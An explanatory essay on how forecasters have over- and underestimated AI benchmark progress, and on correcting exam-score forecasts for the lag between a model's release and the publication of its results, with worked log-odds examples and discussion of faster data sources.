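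The forecasters underestimated progress on MATH. They predicted a score of 21% for June 2023, and the result was 69.6%. The scores they could see came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, models from 2019 and 2020, and the testers hadn't used the step-by-step prompts that later raised scores so much. But nobody had published better results, so faster journals wouldn't have helped.

Weak incentives don't explain the miss either, although the average payout was only about $80 per benchmark. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast 2026 scores on MATH. Minerva scored 50.3% in 2022, which was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

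Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the 2023 round in July 2022, with his reasons. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared them with the results, which were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, so he had expected slightly too much progress on MATH and slightly too little on MMLU. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did a little better.

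He had based his MATH forecast on a list of possible improvements, such as better prompts and larger models, which he thought could easily add 14 points. The actual gain was about 19. He had forgotten that newer models would also train on more data, and that a new record-holding model could be worse than the old one in some respects.

Hypermind's forecasters did worse on MMLU. Their median forecast in July 2022 was 72.5%, and the result lay far outside their range. Steinhardt called the median too low at the time because he calculated that combining the strengths of two published models would already give 74.2%. The forecasters had recent MMLU scores available, which had risen by 0.97 in log-odds over roughly the previous year. Another year at that pace would have given about 85%, but their median implied about a quarter of that pace.

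On MATH, however, repeating the previous year's gain would have given a forecast of 93%, more than 20 points too high, because Minerva had made that gain exceptionally large.

Some of the Hypermind forecasts may also have been old. One participant in the contest asked whether they included predictions from 2021 that nobody had updated, and the published results don't show whether they did. The same participant had skipped the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's score many months before the public did, a delay that outside forecasters could not have made up for.

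Forecasters also had to predict what developers would report. Under the rules of Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, an unreleased model could count, but only after a paper or an official announcement gave its score. The rules for MATH also excluded methods that used certain training data. The paper that reported the 69.6% score included one such method, which scored about ten points higher.

The most accurate forecast is also the least informative. The final median forecast for MMLU in June 2023 was 86.6%, with a middle half from 85.6% to 87.9%, according to Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*. OpenAI had published GPT-4's score of 86.4% in March, so many of these forecasters probably knew it and only had to judge whether anyone would beat it by the deadline.

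### Caplan's bet on exam grades

In January 2023, Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave ChatGPT the midterm exam he had just set his labour economics students. He had predicted a C−. ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100, a D, as he reported in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*. He concluded that enthusiasts had been showing off the best examples.

Matthew Barnett, who studied AI trends at Epoch AI, offered him a bet. Caplan (2023), in *AI Bet!*, set out the terms:

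- By 30 January 2029, Caplan gives his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses.
- The AI takes each exam once, and Caplan grades it like a student.
- Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five of the six. Otherwise Caplan wins $500.
- Barnett can appeal to another economist if an exam or its grading seems unfair.

Caplan argued from the track record of new technologies, estimating that at least 95% of them promise far more than they deliver. One reader objected that always predicting disappointment would be right 95% of the time but would miss every technology that mattered.

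Barnett, by contrast, saw the same D as the latest step in rapid progress. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, he pointed out that ten years earlier a program could rarely produce a coherent answer to such a question, let alone a correct one.

GPT-4 came out in March. Barnett ran it on the same midterm, tried to imitate Caplan's strict marking, and gave it 66. Caplan then marked a separate GPT-4 attempt himself.

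| Model and exam | Marked by | Marks | Needed for an A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, autumn 2022 midterm | Caplan | 31 of 100 | 60 |
| GPT-4, same midterm | Barnett | 66 of 100 | 60 |
| GPT-4, same midterm | Caplan | 73 of 100 | 60 |
| GPT-4, new midterm | Caplan | 74 of 90 | 50 |

GPT-4 scored 73 on Caplan's midterm, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he wouldn't have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B in 2026, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. On his grading scale, that is a rise of roughly five marks a year. GPT-4 came out three and a half months after ChatGPT and scored 42 marks higher.

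Caplan first suspected that GPT-4 had been trained on the exam, because he had posted the questions and model answers on his blog. Friends assured him that the training data didn't include the post. He then gave GPT-4 an exam from another course, and it got another A, as he reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*.

Caplan's mistake came from guessing how fast ChatGPT would improve. He had only one test result, which can't show a rate of improvement, so he based his guess on other technologies. Outdated information played almost no part, since ChatGPT was less than six weeks old when he published its grade. Giving the same test to an older OpenAI model would have helped him more than testing ChatGPT sooner.

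Even with a second result, a forecaster who took the 42-mark jump as the normal pace would have been just as wrong about the next year and a half, when OpenAI's scores on MedQA rose by only 5.5 points. The marks are also uncertain. On the minimum wage question, Barnett gave the GPT-4 answer he graded 8 out of 20, and Caplan gave the one he graded 17.

Caplan didn't concede, because he still thought he had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. Barnett wasn't yet sure that GPT-4 could win the bet, because 66 was not far above the cutoff.

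Barnett had himself been too cautious in 2022, when he and Tamay Besiroglu offered a bet against people who expected very powerful AI within a few years. The bet's milestones included scores on MMLU and MATH. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* records that Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4's release, and Besiroglu that December.

One of them later explained the mistake on *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a page on the prediction market Manifold. They hadn't thought carefully about the milestones, and hadn't noticed that, based on past trends, they would lose unless progress slowed a lot. They could have worked this out from the scores already published when they offered the bet. The same page put Caplan's chance of winning his own bet at 7%.

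### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on general forecasting questions) about threats to humanity, and included short-term questions on AI benchmarks. It ran from June to October 2022 and, according to Hadshar, participants could not change their forecasts after 31 October, a month before ChatGPT was released.

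The outcomes of 38 questions are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
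| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated the scores, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. The same people were far too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they didn't underestimate technology in general.

Old information clearly hurt forecasts in the first stage of the tournament. Steinhardt notes that the superforecasters initially gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% in 2024, because they had missed Minerva's score of 50%. The Minerva paper was already public, though they may have run out of time to read it. AI experts gave much higher initial forecasts, perhaps because they had heard about Minerva's result.

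By the final stage, the superforecasters had raised their MATH forecasts considerably, and at least one participant had cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress. They still gave the score that models reached only a 9.3% chance. Most of the remaining error must therefore have come from expecting slower progress or waiting for evidence that did not yet exist.

Steinhardt's comparison gives a rough idea of how quickly the forecasts became outdated. In August 2023, Metaculus forecasters saw a 50% chance that the 2024 MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, an outcome the superforecasters themselves had given a 5% chance. They saw a 30% chance that it would exceed the AI experts' 95th percentile. GPT-4 had come out between the two sets of forecasts, but Metaculus also has different forecasters, and the two effects can't be separated using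 the published figures.

Across all 38 questions, a simple rule that extended the current trend beat the typical participant. The Forecasting Research Institute says the rule did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. AI benchmark scores are neither, so the overall result is little evidence that extrapolation predicts them well.

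### Forecasts that were accurate or too high

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) mentions a July 2021 analysis of 64 Metaculus questions about AI. The analysis found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had overestimated the speed of progress rather than underestimated it.

The best recent evidence comes from a survey in which 421 people predicted benchmark scores for the end of 2025. While it was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best scores on several of the tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts with the results:

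| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | After o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

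Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and the one for programming was too high. Respondents' 80% intervals were also sensible, since between 70% and 87% of them contained the result, depending on the benchmark. However, fewer than half of the respondents gave a valid interval.

These forecasters were not typical, since half of them expected machines that beat human workers at every task by 2030. Their success shows that good forecasts of benchmarks were possible in 2025, but the general public or the average AI researcher might have done much worse. The forecasters who expected such machines sooner did not predict the benchmarks any better than the others.

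Forecasts of FrontierMath scores offer a rare direct test of how outdated information affects accuracy. The median forecast before o3 was around 30% below the final result, and the median after o3 was around 10% too high. Both groups were asked the same question about the same deadline, so most of the earlier group's error probably came from not having seen o3's result. The later group gave that result too much weight. Epoch AI's analyst made the same mistake in May 2025, expecting a score clearly above 50% and considering even 75% reasonable.

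Part of that overshoot may come from forecasters starting from OpenAI's own figure of 24% for o3. Epoch AI, which used its own tests for the final result, got at most 18.7% for the same model, so 24% was too high a starting point.

In programming, the median forecast was seven points too high, even though an outdated reference score should have lowered it. The survey's organisers updated that score only several weeks after opening the survey, so some people reasoned from 55% instead of 71.7%. Respondents thought that developers would train their models hard for this well-known test and that scores would soon approach their ceiling.

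The Cybench forecast, by contrast, was 20 points too low. Some respondents ignored the existing trend because the tasks looked difficult. Others expected developers not to publish high scores, since strong hacking skills would attract scrutiny, so their forecasts depended as much on what developers would report as on what models could do. The respondents' explanations are too short to show how much each consideration mattered.

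Results can be out of date as well. The RE-Bench score of 1.13 came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the benchmark's seven tasks. Nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which might have scored higher, so the forecast that looks nearly perfect could have been too low.

The two kinds of error are easiest to separate in the survey's question about revenue. Respondents predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together reach $16 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but the figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion.

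Applying the respondents' implied growth to the newer figure gives about $22 billion, which closes 40% of the gap. Many of them wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Using that growth instead, Epoch AI gets at most $19.2 billion, which closes just over a fifth of the gap. Either way, most of the error came from revenue growing faster than they expected.

Extending a trend has also worked fairly well for ForecastBench, which compares the predictions of AI models with those of superforecasters. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* extended the models' steady improvement in a straight line and estimated that they would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. They probably had by July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity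 with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The estimate was a few months too late but well inside its interval.

### How surveys of forecasters age

The human forecasts in that comparison relied on superforecasters' predictions that the institute had last collected in 2024, so it had to estimate how superforecasters would have done on newer questions. It warns that this estimate becomes less reliable over time, and it planned to collect new predictions in autumn 2026.

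Forecasts are published with the same delays as test results. The results of the 2022 tournament came out in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the tournament, appeared more than two years after participants submitted their last forecasts. A reader who takes it as current expert opinion would be relying on forecasts from people who had not yet used ChatGPT.

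Newer surveys are published faster. The Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel of AI experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026 and reported the answers in June. But those answers predate the rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index from 15.8% in July to 41.3% in November, so the report doesn't show how many panelists would have changed their forecasts after seeing them.

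## Correcting a forecast for publication lag

When the latest published exam score comes from an old model, a forecaster can still estimate what the best current model would score. This estimate is called a nowcast. Claims about what AI can do today need this correction, unlike dated statements of what one model scored.

The correction has six steps:

1. Date each result by the model's release and by the test, because the publication date mostly reflects how long research takes.
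2. Keep only the best score available at each date. A weaker model that comes out later doesn't undo what a stronger one could already do.
3. Adjust separately for a cheaper model and for weak elicitation. Both lower a score for reasons that have nothing to do with the date.
4. Convert the scores to log-odds and fit a trend, because gains in percentage points shrink near 100% even if models improve steadily.
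5. Carry the trend from the model's release to today, which gives the nowcast.
6. Carry it on to the forecast date and widen the interval, because an error in the rate grows with every month.

### Dating and selecting the results

A model snapshot doesn't change after release, so its score belongs at the release date, even if researchers tested it later. The test date still helps identify which model a name like "ChatGPT" refers to and which prompts and tools the testers could have used.

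A model's release date is a misleading starting point for a forecast if better models were already available, as they were when the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo came out. A forecaster with no other data should date that snapshot's score to late 2022, when the best available model was about as strong.

For the second step, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) keeps a model only if it scored higher than every earlier release. It also repeats the analysis with one value per day, filling in the days between records, so that a period with many releases doesn't look like one of fast progress.

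The highest of many scores is partly due to luck. Suppose fifteen models all have a true score of 90% on a 200-question exam. If their errors are independent, the highest of the fifteen scores will average nearly 94%. A record score on a small exam therefore needs a second test before forecasters can base a trend on it.

### Cheaper models and weak set-ups

If a paper tested a cheaper model, the best way to adjust its score is to find a test that gave the same questions to both that model and the stronger model in its family. Without one, the difference in their ECI scores can be used for a rough conversion. GPT-4 is 12.63 ECI points above GPT-3.5 Turbo, and its exam scores were higher by between 0.4 (CFA Level II) and 1.4 (the German medical exam) in log-odds. One ECI point therefore corresponded to 0.03 to 0.11 in log-odds, depending on the exam. If the stronger model is five ECI points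 ahead, a score of 70% becomes 73–80%.

The adjustment for elicitation should come from tests that changed only the set-up. Turning on reasoning raised Kimi K2.5's MedQA score by 1.11 in log-odds. Adding examples, reasoning and tools together raised GPT-4's average on the accounting exams by 0.92 in log-odds. The effect can be larger on tasks for AI agents. Gringras and Salahshoor cite work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which the set-up mattered much more than the model version.

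These adjustments suit a forecast of the best that AI can do, but not a forecast of what people will get from a free chatbot, because those people will be using a cheaper model and a plain prompt.

### A worked example

Suppose a new paper reports 70% for a model that is 15.6 months old, the median age in Gabashvili's collection. The model was the best available when it came out and the researchers set it up well, so the third step changes nothing. If the best score rises by 0.1 in log-odds a month, the calculation is:

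- Starting point: ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85
- Gain since release: 15.6 × 0.1 = 1.56
- Nowcast in log-odds: 0.85 + 1.56 = 2.41
- Nowcast in percent: 1 / (1 + e^−2.41) = 92%

| Assumed gain in log-odds per month | Nowcast | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 84% | 90% |
| 0.10 | 92% | 97% |
| 0.15 | 96% | 99% |

The nowcast applies to the day the paper appears. For someone who finds the paper a year later, the nowcast is in the last column.

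The range of forecasts widens over the year from 1.56 to 2.76 in log-odds. It narrows in percentage points, from 12 to 9, only because the scores are approaching 100%. The lowest rate implies about four times as many mistakes as the highest at the time of the nowcast, and about fourteen times as many a year later.

The rate is the largest source of uncertainty. If the exam had 200 questions, sampling error adds about 0.30 in log-odds either way, and ordinary differences in set-up might add the same amount. Assuming these errors are independent, combining them with the 0.78 from the rate gives 0.89 either way, or a range from 82% to 96%. That is barely wider than the range from the rate alone, so a forecaster should focus mostly on choosing the rate.

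Guessing and faulty answer keys need some care. For one benchmark with both problems, Epoch AI first rescales the scores:

adjusted score = (score − guessing rate) / (highest possible score − guessing rate)

On a four-option exam with a practical maximum of 97%, a score of 70% becomes 62.5% when rescaled so that chance is 0% and the maximum is 100%. Adding 1.56 in log-odds and converting back gives 89%, compared with 92% without rescaling. However, the rate of improvement has to be on the same scale as the score. Rescaling raises the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on MedQA from 1.28 to 1.67 in log-odds, and increasing the assumed rate in proportion brings the nowcast back to 92%. In this example, rescaling the score without the rate would give a worse estimate than leaving both unadjusted.

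### Choosing the rate

The results in earlier sections give quite different rates:

| Exam | Models compared | Months between releases | Log-odds per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | GPT-3.5 to o1-preview | 21½ | 0.15 |
| MedQA | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 | 0.06 |
| CFA Level II | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 | 0.09 |
| CFA Level I | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 | 0.08 |
| Neurology board-style questions | GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 | 32 | 0.05 |
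| DiagnosisArena | o1 to GPT-6 Sol | about 21 | 0.05 |

The assumed rate of 0.1 a month is lower than MedQA's during its steepest rise but higher than all the other rates. At 0.05 to 0.09 a month, the nowcast would be 84–90%, so 92% is probably a little high for a typical exam. MedQA's lower rate is partly due to its score ceiling, which GPT-5 had already reached.

MedQA scores also provide a check on the method. GPT-4 scored 78.9% in March 2023. A forecaster who added 0.1 a month in log-odds would have expected about 95% in August 2024, when GPT-4o scored 84.4%. A month later, o1-preview scored 96%, which matched the forecast. The long-run rate was about right, but the forecast would have been too high for most of that time. The lower end of the range in the worked example should therefore drop to about 76%, to allow for another period when scores rise by only 0.02 a month.

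A rate from one exam may not transfer to another, even if the same models take both. Epoch AI's statistical model shows why. It estimates the probability p that a model answers a question correctly from the model's ability θ, the question's difficulty b and its discrimination a, which measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a(θ − b)

If ability rises by r a month, the log-odds of a correct answer rise by a × r. This rate depends on the question's discrimination, a, but not on its difficulty, so the same improvement in a model can raise the log-odds quickly on one question and slowly on another. An exam mixes questions of different difficulty, which flattens the curve further. The formula also represents ability as a single number, but GPT-4 gained much more in medical knowledge than in arithmetic.

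The ECI gives a second estimate of the rate. Under the conversion above, a rise of about 15 ECI points a year, or 1.25 a month, equals 0.04 to 0.14 in log-odds a month. This supports the range in the worked example more than its middle value.

### The false slowdown

Charts of AI progress often plot each score at its paper's publication date. If every paper appeared 15.6 months after its model, such a chart would have the right slope but run 15.6 months late. If the lag is growing, the chart also understates the pace of progress. At the rate the lag grows in Bin Tareaf and colleagues' data, steady progress would look a third slower than it is.

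Gringras and Salahshoor plotted the average ECI score of the models in papers, by month of publication, alongside the score of the best model available. The papers' average was 7.6 points behind in April 2023 and 22.5 points behind in April 2026. Anyone who saw only the papers' average would conclude that AI was improving much more slowly than it was.

Plotting the scores by model release date removes this problem, but the plot is still incomplete for the newest models because most papers on them haven't appeared yet. Only a quarter of the publications in Gabashvili's collection tested a model less than 284 days old. If the volume of research stayed constant, about three quarters of the papers on a nine-month-old model would not have appeared yet. The best published score for a recent model therefore comes from a few early tests or is missing.

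The bar exam is an extreme case of publication lag. On a chart, the lack of MBE results for reasoning models would make progress appear to stop after GPT-4.

Epidemiologists face the same problem during an outbreak. A chart of cases by the day symptoms began nearly always falls over the last few days, because health authorities haven't yet received reports of many recent cases. If they normally receive 40% of reports within three days, and by Friday they have received 200 for Tuesday, the epidemiologist estimates that Tuesday's total is 500.

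A forecaster can't scale up exam scores the way epidemiologists scale up case counts, because the missing papers concern better models, while unreported cases are similar to those already counted. It is safer to leave roughly the last nine months out of the fit, or to fill them with results from faster sources. The delay also changes. Gabashvili cites an analysis of 62 models and more than 108,000 citing papers, in which research use of a model peaked 27% sooner with each later release year. A forecaster can re-estimate the delay over time, as epidemiologists do during an outbreak.

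Economists have a related problem with growth figures, which statistical agencies first estimate within weeks and then revise as more complete data arrive. Economists keep the successive versions, called vintages, so they can judge an old forecast by the figures its author had at the time.

AI measurements change too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* records that METR expanded its set of tasks for a second version of its measurements, and in March 2026 corrected a statistical mistake that had affected the measurements. Forecasters should therefore save a dated copy of the scores they used. Without one, nobody can later tell whether old data or a wrong rate made a forecast fail.

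### When the exam is saturated

The correction stops being useful once the best models reach an exam's ceiling. For example, it might estimate a current score of 99% on a test where errors in the answer key limit scores to 97%. The forecaster then has to switch to a harder test in the same field, as medical researchers did with DiagnosisArena, or to a general index.

The ECI can keep rising because it combines many benchmarks of different difficulty. But it measures general ability, not skill in medicine or law. Gringras and Salahshoor quote Epoch AI's warning that a specialised model can score low on the ECI while being very capable in its own field, and that developers can train for particular benchmarks.

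Harder tests also need checking before use. Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks and judged one sound and three flawed, but found too little information to judge the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Benchmarks can also quickly become too easy to measure further progress. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for a task that the model completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long.

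In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisits a forecast made on 14 January, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. Cotra had predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% range from 15 to 40. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would mean almost no progress since January, and the high end would already exceed the year-end forecast. Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative, but METR's test is too close to its limit to show by how much.

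METR has since added tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, the November update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure".

### Has progress sped up?

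A trend fitted to old data is too slow if progress has since accelerated, as it has on general measures. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. It also found that METR's time horizons grew 40% faster from October 2024. *METR Time Horizons* found a larger change, with horizons doubling about every 3.5 months among models from 2024 and 2025, compared with every seven months on the original trend.

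To test for acceleration, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the earlier part of each data series and checked how well they predicted later data, mainly over the next six months. Progress had sped up on three of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

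The fourth measure, a programming test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts and no outside tools, a setup developers haven't focused on. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change.

There are signs of a further acceleration since late 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining how quickly its models were improving. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

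The figure fell to 1.4 when all developers' models were included, and this lower figure is more relevant to a forecast of the best available AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, and that the case for a lasting change depends on models Anthropic hasn't released.

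Public scores since then are consistent with some acceleration. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI in November 2026, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so the best score rose by at most 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 a year.

Faster progress makes the same publication lag more costly:

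| Pace of progress | ECI points a year | Points gained in 15.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | 8 | 10 |
| After April 2024 | 15 | 20 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2 | 19 | 25 |

At the latest pace, a typical paper misses about two and a half times as much progress as it would have before April 2024, even though the model it tests is no older. Journal readers also learn about an acceleration late. With a lag of 15.6 months, typical papers would begin to show the April 2024 change only in about August 2025.

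For the exam in the worked example, multiplying the rate of 0.1 by 1.4 would raise the nowcast from 92% to 95%. But a faster rise in the ECI is only weak evidence of a faster rise on a particular exam. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the results. Newsroom America reports that models still did poorly in METR's tests on work that takes judgement. The models designed evaluations, but METR staff found none of them useful.

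Measurements of the trend are also more reliable than those of the level. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for more uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

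### Faster sources

A forecaster can also reduce the correction by starting from a newer result. Every faster source has weaknesses of its own:

| Source | Usual delay after a model's release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' system cards | none | the developer chooses the tests and the set-up |
| Independent leaderboards | days to about three months | some models missing; few professional exams |
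| Government testing | from none to several months | selective publication; focus on security risks |
| Preprints | about seven months | no peer review; often an old model |
| International AI Safety Report updates | months | summaries of other people's results |

A system card is a document that a developer publishes about a new model, usually on the day of release. OpenAI's 2023 exam table was this kind of publication, so readers had GPT-4's bar exam score immediately. Newer announcements may not include any licensing exam. The gains that *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* lists from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 announcement are on tests of agents, health questions, computer use and web browsing.

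Independent leaderboards are the best first check on a developer's figures, because they test models from different companies in similar ways. METR needs at least one to two weeks per model. It added GPT-5 in the week of its release but took eleven weeks to add Gemini 3 Pro. Its record up to May 2026 lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models it hadn't measured, and METR warns readers not to treat the page as a complete list of the most capable models. A flat stretch on a leaderboard can therefore be another false slowdown, caused by newer models that haven't been added yet.

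Government testers sometimes get access to a model before the public. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 before its release and published their findings in December 2024, the month the full version came out. Both institutes focus mainly on risks such as hacking and biological weapons, so their results are more useful for forecasting general trends than for forecasting scores on a medical or bar exam.

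Preprints are the most likely of these sources to cover the relevant exam. The models they test have a median age of about seven months, which would reduce the correction in the worked example by more than half. But some new preprints test models almost two years old, so a recent posting date doesn't guarantee recent models.

The International AI Safety Report, a research review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, published two shorter updates in October and November 2025, between its full reports of January 2025 and February 2026. The updates are useful for checking whether experts think a trend has changed, but less so for choosing the starting score for a forecast, because each figure is as old as the study it comes from.

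A forecaster can take the current score level from the newest independent result and use the developer's figures to fill in the last few weeks. Slower academic studies are still useful for learning how much the test set-up affects scores and what kinds of mistakes models make.

### Objections to the correction

Developers report selectively and can claim more than their evidence supports. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and found that its section on AI research didn't adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the section relied on a survey with weaknesses in its sample size and questions. Companies can also limit what outside reviewers publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

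Test scores are easier to check than conclusions of this kind, because outsiders can rerun many of the tests once the model is public. A constant bias in the scores affects the level but not the trend, though a bias that grew over time would distort both. On FrontierMath, OpenAI's 24% for o3 was 0.32 in log-odds above Epoch AI's 18.7%. At 0.1 a month, that is about three months of progress, much less than the 15.6 months lost by waiting for a typical paper, but this is only one case. METR suggests that Anthropic's models may have seemed to speed up more than the field as a whole because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

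A second objection is that the correction assumes the trend will continue. *METR Time Horizons* includes a scenario in which doubling times return to seven months by the end of 2026. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is strong evidence against using a benchmark trend to forecast real work, but much weaker evidence against projecting an exam score forward to a newer model on the same exam.

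A forecaster who leaves the old score unchanged is also making an assumption, that nothing has improved since the model's release. For most exams where scores are still below the ceiling, assuming a modest upward trend has been more accurate. The nowcast covers months that have already passed, so a forecaster can check it by running the exam on a current model, often for a few hundred dollars or less. Only the part of the calculation after today depends on the future, so the interval has to keep widening there.

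The third objection, that the correction can count the same gain twice, is right if the forecaster is careless. A model's age at publication already includes the journal's delay, so adding the typical four and a half months of editorial delay to the 15.6 months would wrongly raise the nowcast from 92% to 95%. Similarly, the gap Gringras and Salahshoor measure between a paper's model and the best one already includes any shortfall from choosing a cheaper version.

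They also show how quickly several corrections multiply. If nine features of a test each leave a model with 95% of its ability, and their effects are independent, the model keeps 63% overall. At 90% each, it keeps 39%. In their illustration with a programming test, the combined figure is about 12%. But they warn that the features interact, and that four of the factors compare different models as well as different set-ups. The reasoning factor, for instance, also includes a change from Claude Opus 4.6 to the older Opus 4. A forecaster who used these factors and then added a trend for newer models would count part of the improvement twice.

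With exam scores, this mistake is most likely to involve reasoning. GPT-4o scored 84.4% on MedQA with a plain prompt and would have scored about 92% with Medprompt. The gain from plain-prompt GPT-4o to o1-preview was 1.49 in log-odds. Adding all of it to the 92% gives 98%, or half as many mistakes as o1-preview actually made, because part of the gain came from reasoning that Medprompt had already supplied. The trend and the starting score should therefore be measured with the same kind of set-up.
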